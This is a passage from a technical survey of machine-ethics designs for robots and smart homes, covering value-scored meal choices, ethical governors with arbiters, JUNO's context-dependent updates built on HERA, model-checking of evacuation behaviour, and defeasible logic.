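| Meal | Effect on desire, health, wealth, sustainability | Published case | Only desire is low | The meal after that |
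|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 6,554 | 949 | 389 |
| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 7,641 | 1,326 | 571 |
| Local pizza | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 9,521 | 809 | 964 |
| Multinational's "evil" pizza | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 11,150 | 550 | 600 |

The local pizza would leave the values at 130, 47, 60 and 28.5. The shortfalls are then 0, 53, 40 and 71.5, and their squares add up to about 9,521. The frozen meal does much better. Even eating nothing would do better, at 9,300, because the person's desire is already above its target and the pleasure of pizza doesn't improve the score. The formula, the numbers or the reported result must be wrong, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

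The other two columns apply the same formula to an invented case, to show how past choices affect later ones. Suppose desire has dropped to 60 and the other values are at 100. The agent chooses the evil pizza, and eating it leaves the values at 80, 95, 90 and 95. If nothing decays before the next meal, the agent then chooses the frozen meal, and the evil pizza ranks third. The agent has no rule against eating pizza twice in a row, but the first pizza satisfied some of the desire and used up some health and money, so a second is worth less.

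### Rules or numbers

Cointe and colleagues require the programmer to specify which actions support which values, which actions are moral, and which principles take priority. The programmer has to decide whether nuclear power counts against renewable energy, for example, but not by how much. Cranefield and colleagues require a number for every effect of a plan on a value, as well as targets, saliences and a rate of decay. These numbers must share a scale, so the programmer has to decide whether the pleasure of a pizza is four times as large as its harm to health. Mistakes in these numbers are harder to spot than mistakes in the rules that Cointe and colleagues use.

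The two agents also treat conflicts between values differently. The share-trading agent refused EDF because of one moral objection, and no number of environmental benefits would have changed that. The meal robot always trades values against each other. In the published case, it ranks toast above both pizzas because toast is cheap and sustainable, even though it is the unhealthiest meal. To rule out a meal that was dangerous for the user, a programmer would need a guard or a strict ranking like ETHAN's.

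Cranefield and colleagues' model assumes that two opposed values, such as personal achievement and benevolence, cannot be important at the same time. This avoids some of the hardest conflicts and fits Schwartz's general picture of human values, but it is an awkward restriction for a robot whose user cares strongly about both.

More recent work tries to take some of these decisions off the programmer's hands. Osman's *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) sets out a plan for building value-aware agents, starting with learning human values and representing them formally. In *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez propose an agent that uses natural language processing to interpret its surroundings in terms of human values.

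*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to compare plans. The model is instructed to consider the agent's value preferences and current state, compare the estimated gains from each plan, and choose "the best trade-off of value gain, cost, and feasibility". It must also explain its choice. Cranefield and colleagues' solver does a similar job, but readers can recalculate its scores by hand and find that the local pizza should not have been chosen. They cannot check a language model's written explanation that way.

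## Several ethical reasoners under one arbiter, 2018 to 2021

The meal robot's programmer had supplied the numbers for how a pizza would affect someone's health or savings. A robot that had to work out such effects itself would probably need a different method for each. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed splitting the ethical governor into parts. Each ethical consideration, such as safety or privacy, would have its own evidential reasoner, a component that gathers and assesses the relevant evidence. Another component, the arbiter, would decide between them. Dennis and other colleagues presented a first version in 2020 and a general-purpose one in 2021, which they tried on a simulated radiation site and a simulated house.

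### Different evidence for different considerations

The consequence engine simulated movement, which suits reasoning about safety but not privacy. Dennis and Fisher think simulating the flow of information might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not within a small group such as a family.

Respecting people's autonomy may require the robot to ask questions. Dennis and Fisher give the example of smoking. People may smoke in their own homes, but society also spends a good deal on making sure they know the risks. A home-support robot might check that the householder knows them and, if so, leave the matter alone from then on. It would have to ask, because simulating the smoke could not show what the householder knows.

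Some earlier systems handled several considerations by giving each one a score. GenEth, by Michael and Susan Anderson, learned from ethicists' judgements how to compare two actions by their scores. On a simulated NAO robot, it used eight ethical features to choose between six actions, such as recharging and reminding a patient to take medicine. Its rule divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict. Dennis and Fisher point out that "good" was a far more abstract feature than "readiness", which was mostly a matter of battery charge. GenEth also needed something else to turn the situation into scores first, a job Dennis and Fisher wanted to give to the evidential reasoners.

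In their design, the robot's ordinary controller sends its options to the arbiter. Each evidential reasoner assesses those options in its own way and reports the result as logic or equations. The arbiter compares the reports and replies to the controller. Dennis and Fisher wanted a declarative arbiter so that people could read its priorities in the program. They argue that people put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy without explanation. They decided against standard multi-objective optimisation, a family of numerical methods for finding compromises between competing aims, because it makes decisions harder to understand and verify.

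Splitting the governor also divides the engineering work. The evidential reasoners have to keep up with events, while researchers can verify the arbiter's rules without first establishing how accurate the evidence is. Dennis and Fisher included a politeness reasoner in their diagram because social norms also conflict with one another and sometimes require a robot to act unprompted. They said the architecture did not solve any of the problems they had listed, and they left open, among other things, whether the evidential reasoners could suggest actions of their own.

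### Three kinds of agent

*Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem* (Cardoso, Ene and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, written in Jason, the BDI language that Cointe and colleagues used for their share-trading agents. One evidential reasoner, like the consequence engine, simulated physical outcomes to judge safety. The other used its own history to judge whether the robot was respecting human autonomy. The program was specific to a single application.

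Rafael Cardoso, Angelo Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher then separated the parts that any such governor needs from the parts that depend on the application. They presented the result at EMAS (2021), a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, and published it as *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). Their governor is a group of BDI agents that exchange messages. It has one execution agent, which carries out the chosen action, as well as an arbiter and any number of evidential reasoners. When the system starts, each agent broadcasts its name to the others. The agents then make a decision as follows:

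1. The execution agent reaches a decision that the developer has marked as needing ethical reasoning, and asks every evidential reasoner for a suggestion.
2. Each evidential reasoner picks one action, using its own beliefs, plans and rules. It sends the arbiter its type (such as "safety"), the action and a supporting statement, such as a number for the action's utility.
3. The arbiter counts the suggestions as they arrive. Once it has one from every evidential reasoner, it resets the counter and compares them.
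4. The arbiter sends its choice to the execution agent.

Jason agents normally work on several intentions at once, so two suggestions arriving together could cause a miscount. The team therefore made the arbiter finish recording each message before doing anything else. But the plans they describe set no deadline, so if one evidential reasoner crashed, the arbiter would keep waiting for its suggestion. A robot that had to stop someone from falling into a hole would need a time limit.

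Reusable code handles the messages, the counting and two methods of choosing between suggestions. The developer imports it into each agent and adds application-specific code for how each evidential reasoner picks its action, how much weight the arbiter gives it, and how the execution agent carries out the result. None of this requires changes to Jason or to the BDI cycle. The reusable code allows only one execution agent, though the team expects minor modifications would allow more.

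The execution agent can also examine the arbiter's choice and reject it. Arkin's governor sat between the controller and the weapons, so it could block forbidden commands. In the Jason version, the developer has to make sure the execution agent follows the arbiter's choice.

### A robot at a radiation site

In the first case study, a simulated human and a simulated robot move around a grid in which some cells are radioactive. Radiation is low in yellow cells, medium in orange cells and high in red cells. The human keeps visiting a set of goal positions. The robot aims to keep the human out of the radiation, and the human tries to avoid a radioactive cell after a warning.

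The safety reasoner prefers to keep the robot close enough to warn the human, and the autonomy reasoner prefers to give the human some space. The numbers in brackets are the utilities each reasoner assigns to its suggestions.

| Robot's position | Human's situation | Safety reasoner suggests | Autonomy reasoner suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| away from the human | close to a red cell | move towards the human (3) | stay put (1, or 3 if the human is annoyed) |
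| beside the human | close to a red cell | warn the human | move away (1, or 3 if the human is annoyed) |
| beside the human | in no danger | stay put | move away (2, or 3 if the human is annoyed) |

Near orange and yellow cells, the safety reasoner makes the same suggestions as near red ones but with lower utilities. The human counts as annoyed once the robot has been in the same cell or a neighbouring one for more than three steps in a row. The program counts these steps and lowers the count while the two are apart, so the annoyance can last for a while after the robot leaves.

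The arbiter multiplies each utility by a number for the type of reasoner that sent it. In the published program, this multiplier is 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy. Suppose the robot has spent ten steps beside the human and has just moved off, so the human is still annoyed. The human then comes close to a red cell. The safety reasoner suggests moving towards the human and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, both with a utility of 3. The arbiter calculates:

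safety: 3 × 1.2 = 3.6

autonomy: 3 × 1 = 3

The robot therefore goes to help. With equal multipliers, both suggestions would score 3. The arbiter replaces its current best suggestion only when it finds a higher score, so it would keep whichever one it happened to examine first, and that would decide whether the robot went to help.

The arbiter also starts with a best score of 0, so it can never choose a suggestion worth 0 or less. ETHAN's developers had in mind emergencies in which every option is bad. A developer who wanted to score those options as losses would first have to convert the losses into positive numbers.

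According to *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, the team ran the simulation for 200 steps with each setting of the multipliers. In each step, the robot acted before the human. They counted the warnings, the human's moves into cells of each colour and the decisions each reasoner won. They also recorded the longest unbroken period of annoyance.

Giving autonomy more weight markedly reduced safety. The human stepped into radioactive cells more often, especially red ones when the autonomy reasoner had full control. Giving safety more weight made the robot follow the human around, which annoyed the human more often but did not reduce exposure to radiation. According to the team, the warnings already had high utilities, so extra weight did not produce more of them.

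This is useful for a developer to know, because it means that beyond some point extra weight on safety only makes the robot more of a nuisance. The multipliers also give only coarse control, because only their ratio matters and the utilities take few values. If the safety utilities are whole numbers from 1 to 3, like the autonomy ones, safety multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 lead to the same decisions. With either multiplier, a safety utility of 3 beats an autonomy utility of 3 (it becomes 3.6 or 4.2), while a safety utility of 2 loses to it (it becomes 2.4 or 2.8). The decisions don't change until the safety multiplier reaches 1.5.

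The team reports one run for each setting, with a simulated human who takes notice of warnings, so the results describe this program and not how people behave near robots. The autonomy reasoner measures something narrower than autonomy, namely how long the robot has been close by, regardless of whether it was standing quietly or interrupting the human's work. In Dennis and Fisher's smoking example, the robot respects autonomy by finding out what the person knows and accepting their decision. The inspection robot never checks whether the human already knows about the red cell and has decided to cross it anyway.

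### The highest bid

The team calls this arbiter utilitarian, but a utilitarian would normally add up everything good and bad about an action. If uᵢ(a) is the utility of action a according to reasoner i, and wᵢ is that reasoner's multiplier, the best action would be the one with the highest total:

w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

The arbiter instead receives one action aᵢ from each reasoner and picks the one with the highest individual score, wᵢuᵢ(aᵢ). It has no information about how safe the autonomy reasoner's suggestion is, or how annoying the safety reasoner's suggestion would be.

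The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the robot could also call out a warning from a distance, and both reasoners scored all three actions. The utilities in this example are invented, but the total uses the published multipliers.

| Action | Safety | Autonomy | Weighted total | Highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the human | 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
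| Call out from a distance | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Calling out has the highest total score, as it protects the human fairly well without crowding them. The arbiter would instead send the robot to the human's side. Neither reasoner would suggest calling out, because neither rates it highest.

In Dennis and Fisher's 2018 design, every reasoner assesses the same options, so its arbiter would have had the missing scores. Letting each reasoner propose one action is simpler. A developer can write the safety reasoner without considering what the autonomy reasoner might propose, and can easily see afterwards which reasoner won and by how much.

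Taking the highest bid also avoids a form of double counting. Dennis and Fisher had asked whether avoiding collisions with people and avoiding collisions with aircraft should count as separate considerations, since both concern safety. If each had its own reasoner, an arbiter that added scores might count the same crash twice. Splitting a consideration this way doesn't change the highest bid, as long as the utilities stay the same. Still, safety and autonomy often conflict, and an arbiter that overlooks compromises seems poorly suited to deciding between them.

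### Smoke in a teenager's room

The second case study replaces the numbers with a simple form of deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, required or forbidden. The air-conditioning system in a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and the agent that runs the house consults four evidential reasoners. Each can suggest only one action, which it labels "yes", "no" or "maybe". The label is "maybe" when neither condition below holds.

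| Rank and reasoner | Suggested action | "Yes" if | "No" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | warn the parents | the parents are at home | smoking is legal for minors and the parents are out |
| 2. Legal | warn the authorities | smoking is illegal for minors, it has happened before and the parents are out | smoking is legal for minors |
| 3. Privacy | warn the teenager | it is the first time | it has happened before and the parents are at home |
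| 4. Reliability | log the event | logging is on and there is enough smoke to pass a threshold | logging is off |

The arbiter sends every "yes" suggestion to the house. If there are none, it sends the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner. If all the answers are "no", the house does nothing.

In the sample run, the team gave the program no beliefs about the law, the parents or previous incidents, so conditions that required such a belief failed and conditions that required its absence succeeded. Only the privacy reasoner answered "yes", so the house warned the teenager. This was a mild and sensible response, but the run tested very little of the mechanism. The arbiter did not use the ranks, because it needs them only to choose between "maybe" answers.

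The weakness appears in a different case, where smoking is illegal for minors, this is the second incident, the parents are out, and there is plenty of smoke in the room. The legal reasoner answers "yes" to warning the authorities, the reliability reasoner answers "yes" to logging the event, and the other two answer "maybe". The arbiter passes on both "yes" suggestions, and the house carries out the first one on the list. The order of the list therefore determines whether the house reports the teenager or just logs the event, even though the legal reasoner outranks the reliability reasoner. With less smoke, only the legal reasoner would answer "yes", and the house would report the teenager.

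The privacy reasoner cannot prevent this. The team considers this arbiter closer to a classical ethical governor because it discards suggestions marked "no", but each reasoner can mark only its own suggestion. The privacy reasoner can advise against speaking to the teenager but not against contacting the authorities, which is surely the greater threat to the teenager's privacy. The team notes that a developer could give the house a more elaborate way to choose from the list, or let it carry out every "yes". Neither change would help. The privacy reasoner would also need to assess the other reasoners' suggestions, as the 2018 design intended.

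### Who sets the weights

In both case studies the developer sets the multipliers or ranks. The team offers the radiation simulation partly as a way to choose multipliers by trying several and looking at the results. In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis suggests that stakeholders could "in theory" approve a system's rules or utilities as a fair expression of their values. The slides also list how to identify the stakeholders as an open question. At a radiation site, the stakeholders might include the worker, the employer and the safety regulator, who could easily disagree about how closely a robot should follow the worker.

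Asking stakeholders to approve a multiplier of 1.2 would make little sense, because a multiplier means nothing without the utilities it scales. Doubling all the autonomy utilities has the same effect as doubling the autonomy multiplier. The stakeholders would also have to accept that annoyance begins after three steps. It would be more practical to show them what happens under each setting and ask which result they prefer. A worker can say whether avoiding one step into an orange cell is worth twenty steps with a robot close behind, although the answer might differ at another site.

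The team also wants each reasoner to send the arbiter its reasons, including the beliefs it used. A safety reasoner could then calculate utilities while an autonomy reasoner followed duties. But the arbiter would need a way to compare a utility of 3 with a breach of duty, and the team says researchers have only recently begun to study this.

Even a carefully chosen set of weights may suit only some situations. The multipliers in the radiation study stay fixed throughout a run, so the robot gives the worker's wish for space as much weight during a leak as on a routine inspection.

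## Ethical settings that change with the context, 2021

An operator could raise the radiation robot's safety multiplier by hand when a leak begins, but a robot that adjusts its own settings has to recognise when to change them and what to change. In 2021 Dennis and colleagues, now including Martin Mose Bentzen and Felix Lindner, proposed a general method for this and tried it in a program for running a smart home. In their first example, people generally need to see in the evening but not at night, so a house that gives light the same value at both times will get one of them wrong.

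### A guard and an update

An ethical encoding is the data an ethical reasoner works from, such as utilities or duties. Dennis and colleagues define a situation as a particular time, place and set of people, and a context as a class of similar situations where the same encoding applies. A situation can belong to several contexts. For example, a fire at 3 a.m. belongs to both "fire" and "night".

A context specification is a pair

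⟨φ, f⟩

where φ is a guard, a logical formula that is true in the context, and f is an update, a function that takes an ethical encoding and returns a changed one. The agent applies f when its beliefs satisfy φ. For the radiation robot, φ could be "there is a leak" and f could raise the safety multiplier from 1.2 to 3.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the idea with an energy-saving program that checks the house every ten minutes. If a light is on, the program calculates the utility of switching it off, and switches it off if the utility is above zero. Having the light off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night. In the evening, switching off the light would leave people in the dark, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night the total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off. It also goes off during the day, because sunlight keeps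 visibility good.

A system that reasons purely in logic hardly needs this machinery, since its designer can write "if it is evening, then …" into the rules themselves. A table of utilities cannot contain such conditions, so the guard has to be kept outside it. ETHAN had already tied each ethical concern to a context, but its ranks came from an outside source whose workings were not explained.

### HERA's two tests

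The ethical reasoning comes from an existing software library, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) gave it several ethical principles instead of one. They argued that more people are likely to accept an action that satisfies several principles, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict.

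HERA describes a decision with true-or-false variables for the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. These variables are connected by rules called mechanisms, such as one that makes "people can see" true if it is day or the lights are on. HERA counts x as a cause of y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. This simple definition fails when two causes would each have been enough. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) concede in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that, under this definition, shooting someone who is already dying of poison does not count as a cause of the death.

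The utilitarian test adds up the utilities of everything that would be true after an action:

U(a) = Σ u(c), over all consequences c that hold if the agent does a

An action is permissible if no other available action has a higher total.

The other test follows Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. For an action to be permissible, this must hold for every person p:

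means(p) → end(p)

A person is a means if the action has a consequence that affects them, for better or worse, and brings about one of the action's goals. A person is an end if one of the goals benefits them. Lindner and Bentzen also require that none of the goals harms them, a condition that Dennis and colleagues omit from their shorter summary.

The test can forbid an action that makes everyone happy. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be pleased to see Alice's delight. Bob's only goal is to please Celia, and Alice's delight is a means to it, so the test rejects the gift. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the test permits it. By the same logic, one of a passenger's goals in taking a taxi should be that the driver earns money.

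Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, in which anyone directly affected by the action counts as a means. The two readings differ on the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Diverting it is permissible on the first reading, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five, but forbidden on the stricter reading, because the diversion affects the one person and none of its goals benefits that person. JUNO, the program that Dennis and colleagues built around HERA, uses the first reading.

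On either reading, the test permits Bob to stand by while Alice drowns, since Bob is not using Alice for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that the agent should choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not get either principle to rule out wasting a great artistic talent, although Kant thought this was wrong.

### JUNO's six phases

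JUNO is a BDI agent with a HERA reasoner inside it, and the MCAPL Project distributes its code. The agent repeats six phases:

1. Perception: it adds new percepts to its beliefs and drops earlier ones that its sensors no longer report.
2. Inference: it uses rules to derive further beliefs.
3. Model update: it returns to a default ethical model and applies the update of every context whose guard holds.
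4. Ethical reasoning: it turns the result into a HERA model, asks HERA which actions are permissible and selects one.
5. Action: it carries out the selected action.
6. Clean-up: it removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has just met.

The return to the default in the third phase matters because updates can add goals and background facts but cannot remove them. If the agent applied each update to the previous model, a goal such as "let the parent watch television" would still be in the model the next morning.

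In the original HERA, the designer lists the goals of every action. Dennis and colleagues quickly found that users had difficulty with this, so JUNO has a single list of goals for the whole house. Anything on the list that an action would cause counts as a goal of that action, even if it played no part in the action's selection. The single list is easier to fill in, but this approach departs somewhat from Kant, who was concerned with why someone acts.

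If HERA permits no action, the agent does nothing, without testing whether doing nothing is permissible. A test that only vetoes actions can rule out all of them, leaving the agent in the situation that ETHAN's ranking was meant to avoid. The utilitarian test always permits at least one action, because some action always has the highest total.

### When the lights go on

Dennis and colleagues describe a small model of a home in which the residents' safety has a value of 50, being able to see has a value of 10 and using electricity has a value of −1. Safety is the only default goal. The "day" update adds one background fact, that people can see. The "night" update sets the value of seeing to 0, gives being awake a value of −1 and records that being awake is bad for the residents.

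The paper gives these utilities but not the totals below, which are their sums, assuming that everyone is safe and the lights wake nobody.

| Context | Lights on | Lights off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark evening | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 | 50 | on |
| Day | 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 | 50 + 10 = 60 | off |
| Night | 50 + 0 − 1 = 49 | 50 | off |

The lights waste electricity both during the day and at night. The "day" update changes a fact, since people can see without the lights, while the "night" update changes a value, since nobody wants to see.

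The exact numbers matter little here, because the house turns the lights on in the evening as long as seeing is worth more than the electricity. In the 2023 slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis gives safety a value of 10 and seeing a value of 0 or 2, depending on the context. With seeing at 2, turning the lights on still scores higher in the evening, by 11 to 10.

The model has no "evening" context because the default settings already suit a dark evening. JUNO treats anything it does not believe as false. If the clock failed and the agent believed neither "day" nor "night", it would behave as if it were evening and light the bedrooms until morning. A designer has to choose the default with such failures in mind, since it applies whenever the agent fails to recognise its context.

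A parent who gets up at 3 a.m. to feed a baby exposes a different problem. The "night" update makes seeing worthless, so the house leaves the parent in the dark. In their fuller case study, Dennis and colleagues use the narrower guard "night and awake", under which people do benefit from seeing. But a designer could not simply add this context to the first model, because of a consistency condition. If two guards can be true at the same time, their updates must agree wherever both of them set a value:

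u₁(c) = u₂(c) for every consequence c whose utility both updates set

The same condition applies to whether something affects a person well or badly. Here "night" would set seeing to 0 and "night and awake" would set it higher, so the two are inconsistent. The designer has to narrow the first guard to "night and not awake".

If the contexts are consistent, the agent can apply the updates in any order and needs to consider each context only once. However, every exception makes some other guard longer. If someone added a context for a sleepwalker, for example, the designer would have to revisit the guards for "awake" and "not awake". Defeasible rules, which hold unless contrary information defeats them, are one way to avoid this.

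The condition also does not apply to goals. One context could add the goal of waking a resident for an early flight, and another could add the goal of keeping the house silent for a sleeping baby. Each update only adds to the list of goals, so the pair would count as consistent, and the conflict would appear only when the house had to choose an action.

*Formal Raising* instead keeps its priorities fixed. In its example, avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has priority 40. The program normally keeps a person's information confidential but discloses it in an emergency if silence would cause serious harm. The predicted harm is enough to change the decision, so nobody has to write an "emergency" context.

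One could treat the lights in the same way by replacing "people can see" with "people who need to see can see", which would have the same value day and night. But another component would then have to work out who needs to see, which Dennis and colleagues think current systems do poorly. The program uses a crude guard such as "night" because it lacks that understanding of the household.

### Noisy children

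The games console case began as a conference poster, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*. It is nearly Christmas, a child is making a noise, and the mother has not yet wrapped the presents. Playing video games is bad for the child but would keep the child quiet. The house can turn on the console, turn on the console and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing. Three principles give three answers:

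| Principle | What the house should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | turn on the console | the mother will watch her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping |
| Kantian | turn on the console and remind the mother | the child benefits from the wrapped presents |
| Double effect | nothing | the other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good |

To deal with such disagreements, Bentzen and colleagues suggest asking a human or letting one ethical theory override the others.

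JUNO takes the second approach, using one reasoner at a time and updating its model to fit the context. In the 2021 version, the house can turn on the lights, turn on the console or evacuate. If the parent is watching television, the update makes that a goal of the house and gives the children's silence a positive utility. If the parent is wrapping presents, the update does the same for wrapping. The default model includes wrapping presents as good for the children but has no such entry for the parent watching television.

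The utilitarian house turns on the console in both cases, as long as the children are noisy and there is no fire. The Kantian house turns it on only when the parent is wrapping presents. In both cases it would be using the children as a means, because playing affects them and their silence lets the parent carry on. The goal of wrapping presents benefits the children, so they are also an end. They don't benefit from the parent watching television, so the test rules out the console in that case.

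The veto applies even in the evening, when the children are allowed to play and games are good for them in the model. The reason is the same as in the example of Bob's flowers. The children enjoy the means, but their enjoyment is not a goal. A parent could remove the veto by adding "the children have fun" to the goals of the house, even though what happens to the children would stay the same.

The veto would also disappear if the parent wrapped presents in front of the television. Both guards would then be true and both goals would be on the list. Turning on the console would serve both goals, and the children would benefit from one of them, so the action would pass the Kantian test. It would pass even though the children's interests may be no better served than before, because every goal an action happens to achieve counts as its purpose.

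On a quiet evening, the Kantian test rules out nothing, so turning on the lights and evacuating the house are both permissible. JUNO therefore needs a second method to choose among permissible actions, and Dennis and colleagues reused the utilitarian reasoner for this in their tests. The agent they call Kantian uses the Kantian test only to rule out actions, then chooses among the rest by utilitarian reasoning.

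### Checking every sequence of contexts

Users may want to change the settings of their own homes, for instance when their views on screen time change. Dennis and colleagues think trial and error is good enough for some of these changes, but not where safety is involved or the law imposes limits. They therefore used AJPF, the model checker that had verified ETHAN, to prove this property of both agents:

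□(B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

At every moment, if the agent believes there is a fire, then eventually it tries to evacuate the house. (D stands for an action the agent attempts.)

Here AJPF lets the facts in the guards and inference rules change in every possible way from one cycle to the next. Six such facts would give 64 combinations at each step. The search therefore covers every sequence of contexts, including a fire that starts while the parent is wrapping presents and one that starts at night after a noisy evening.

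The formula sets no deadline, but the proof shows that the house evacuates at once in some of the sequences. In those sequences, the belief in a fire lasts for one cycle and never returns, and the house has no other reason to evacuate, so a later evacuation is impossible.

The proof for the Kantian agent depends on the utilitarian half, because doing nothing in a fire passes the Kantian test, as it did when Alice was drowning. The house evacuates because the Kantian test allows evacuation and the selector then chooses it, since safety has by far the highest utility. If a developer replaced the selector with a random choice, the property would fail.

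Suppose a user who is tired of false alarms adds a "party" context that sets the value of safety to 0. No other context changes that value, so the new one passes the consistency check. But if a fire broke out during a party, evacuating would add no value, and the house could rank turning on the lights above it. AJPF would detect this and return a counterexample in which a party begins, a fire starts, and the house does not evacuate people. The user could then see what was wrong with the setting without understanding the logic.

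AJPF can only find violations of properties that somebody has written down, and Dennis and colleagues report checking one property. A house that evacuated its residents every ten minutes would also satisfy it. Their proof doesn't rule out a house that leaves children in front of a console all day or turns the lights off on a resident.

They also assume that something outside the agent detects the context. A house whose smoke detector has a flat battery still satisfies its property, like the patrol robot with the failed sensor, even if it classifies the children as merely noisy and turns on the games console. A context such as "the parent is watching television" is harder to detect than smoke, because the parent may have fallen asleep or left the room. Mistakes about this context would be more common but would do less damage.

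The proof holds only for the ethical theory that the researchers checked. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2024 that a JUNO house using the principle of double effect would not evacuate after dark, because it first had to turn on the lights, and using electricity counted as a bad means. They suggest that a system that learns its users' values could verify itself again on a set of standard scenarios after each change and flag any preference that conflicts with ordinary ethics.

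Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, had already doubted that repeated checks would be enough. An agent that learns may acquire beliefs and rules that no earlier proof could have covered, and some properties are difficult or impossible to recheck each time it learns something. Costantini instead gives the agent rules for monitoring itself while it runs. Each rule specifies which events trigger the check, what should then be true over a given period and, optionally, how to repair a violation. The agent can also disable a built-in behaviour that breaks an ethical rule it has learned for its current context. These checks are lighter than model checking, but they examine only the current run, so they may detect a violation only when it occurs.

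### Who may change the settings

In a statement at the end of their paper, Dennis and colleagues ask whose ethics the encoding captures, who is left out of the consultation, and when society's values should take precedence over an individual's. JUNO does not resolve these questions. Any context specification can overwrite any utility, whoever wrote it. In the console case, somebody decided when writing the model that the parent's wishes would become goals of the house and the children's would not.

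Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, represent each stakeholder separately. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the law forbids it. The parents' norms support telling the parents and not calling the police. The manufacturer does not want to report its customers unless the law requires it. The law's norms support calling the police. The teenager can object that medical use is not illegal, but the sensors indicate that this use is recreational.

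The program treats these positions as arguments that attack one another. It looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside, and it finds two. One contains the law's argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's. Both include the observation that the use is recreational, which defeats the teenager's objection.

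To choose between the sets, the program compares the values behind each one. One set wins if, for every value behind the other set, it has a value at least as important, and the reverse is not true. Liao and colleagues rank legality highest, so the house calls the police. If the parents' responsibility ranked above legality, the house would tell only the parents. The program considers everyone's position, but the outcome depends on the ordering of values, which Liao and colleagues assume someone has already supplied.

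According to a later description in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), this system first tries to resolve the dilemma from the arguments themselves, and then by combining the stakeholders' norms. It uses context-sensitive rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence only if both attempts fail. A context specification could serve as these rules, with an update that changes whose values come first. For example, the patient's doctor might outrank the family in a medical emergency.

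*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test instead of ranking people from the start. Under this test, an action is permissible if it follows from principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Children's objections about the console would then count, even though children cannot edit the settings. But someone would also have to write a model of each person's values so that the program could determine what that person could reasonably reject.

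Settings can also differ between agents. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), each simulated agent has its own weights for each context. One agent might give health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and swap the two in normal times. Another agent can have different weights in the same pandemic, so knowing the context is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious version of the idea, though so far only as a research agenda. Systems would learn and renegotiate people's ethical preferences while they run, within fixed legal and safety limits. For example, a drone that monitors the environment would always have to follow aviation rules, but how closely it may approach wildlife could depend on the season, and how much it may film could depend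 on whether it is over a nature reserve or near houses. Some conflicts appear only when the context changes, such as when a village holds a festival under the drone's usual route.

JUNO's designers would have to foresee the festival and write a guard for it. Autili and colleagues would instead have designers specify only how the drone acquires and revises preferences, and leave the preferences to be filled in later. They do not yet have a mechanism for this. One question they leave open is how a system could learn from people's feedback without letting them manipulate it. For example, the villagers might overstate how much they mind the drone, or its operator might understate how much it films.

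## Rules with exceptions: defeasible logic for ethical reasoning

When a designer adds a context for a sleepwalker to JUNO, the smart-home agent, other contexts need longer guards. Defeasible logic lets the designer leave the old rules alone and write the exception as a separate rule. The philosopher Donald Nute developed it in the 1980s, and in 2000 Grigoris Antoniou and colleagues published a version that is easy to implement in software. Another philosopher, John Horty, suggested using defeasible logic for ethics. He reads a simple ought, such as "you ought to get vaccinated", as a default, a duty that holds in general but lapses when there is an exception. In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (2021), Dennis and Perea del Olmo combined Horty's oughts with Antoniou's logic and tried the result on two cases.

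### A whale that does not live on land

In ordinary logic, new information can add conclusions but never remove any. In *Defeasible Reasoning over Facts and Norms*, Neufeld uses birds to show why this is a problem. If birds can fly and sparrows are birds, then sparrows can fly, but by the same reasoning, so can penguins. Adding the rule that penguins cannot fly produces a contradiction, because the earlier conclusion still stands. A defeasible logic instead withdraws the conclusion that penguins can fly.

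Dennis and Perea del Olmo explain the parts of the logic with a whale called Charly:

- A fact is something the program takes as certain: Charly is a whale.
- A strict rule has no exceptions: whales are mammals.
- A defeasible rule usually holds: mammals live on dry land.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one: whales do not live on dry land.
- The superiority relation ranks conflicting rules. Here it puts the defeater above the rule about mammals.

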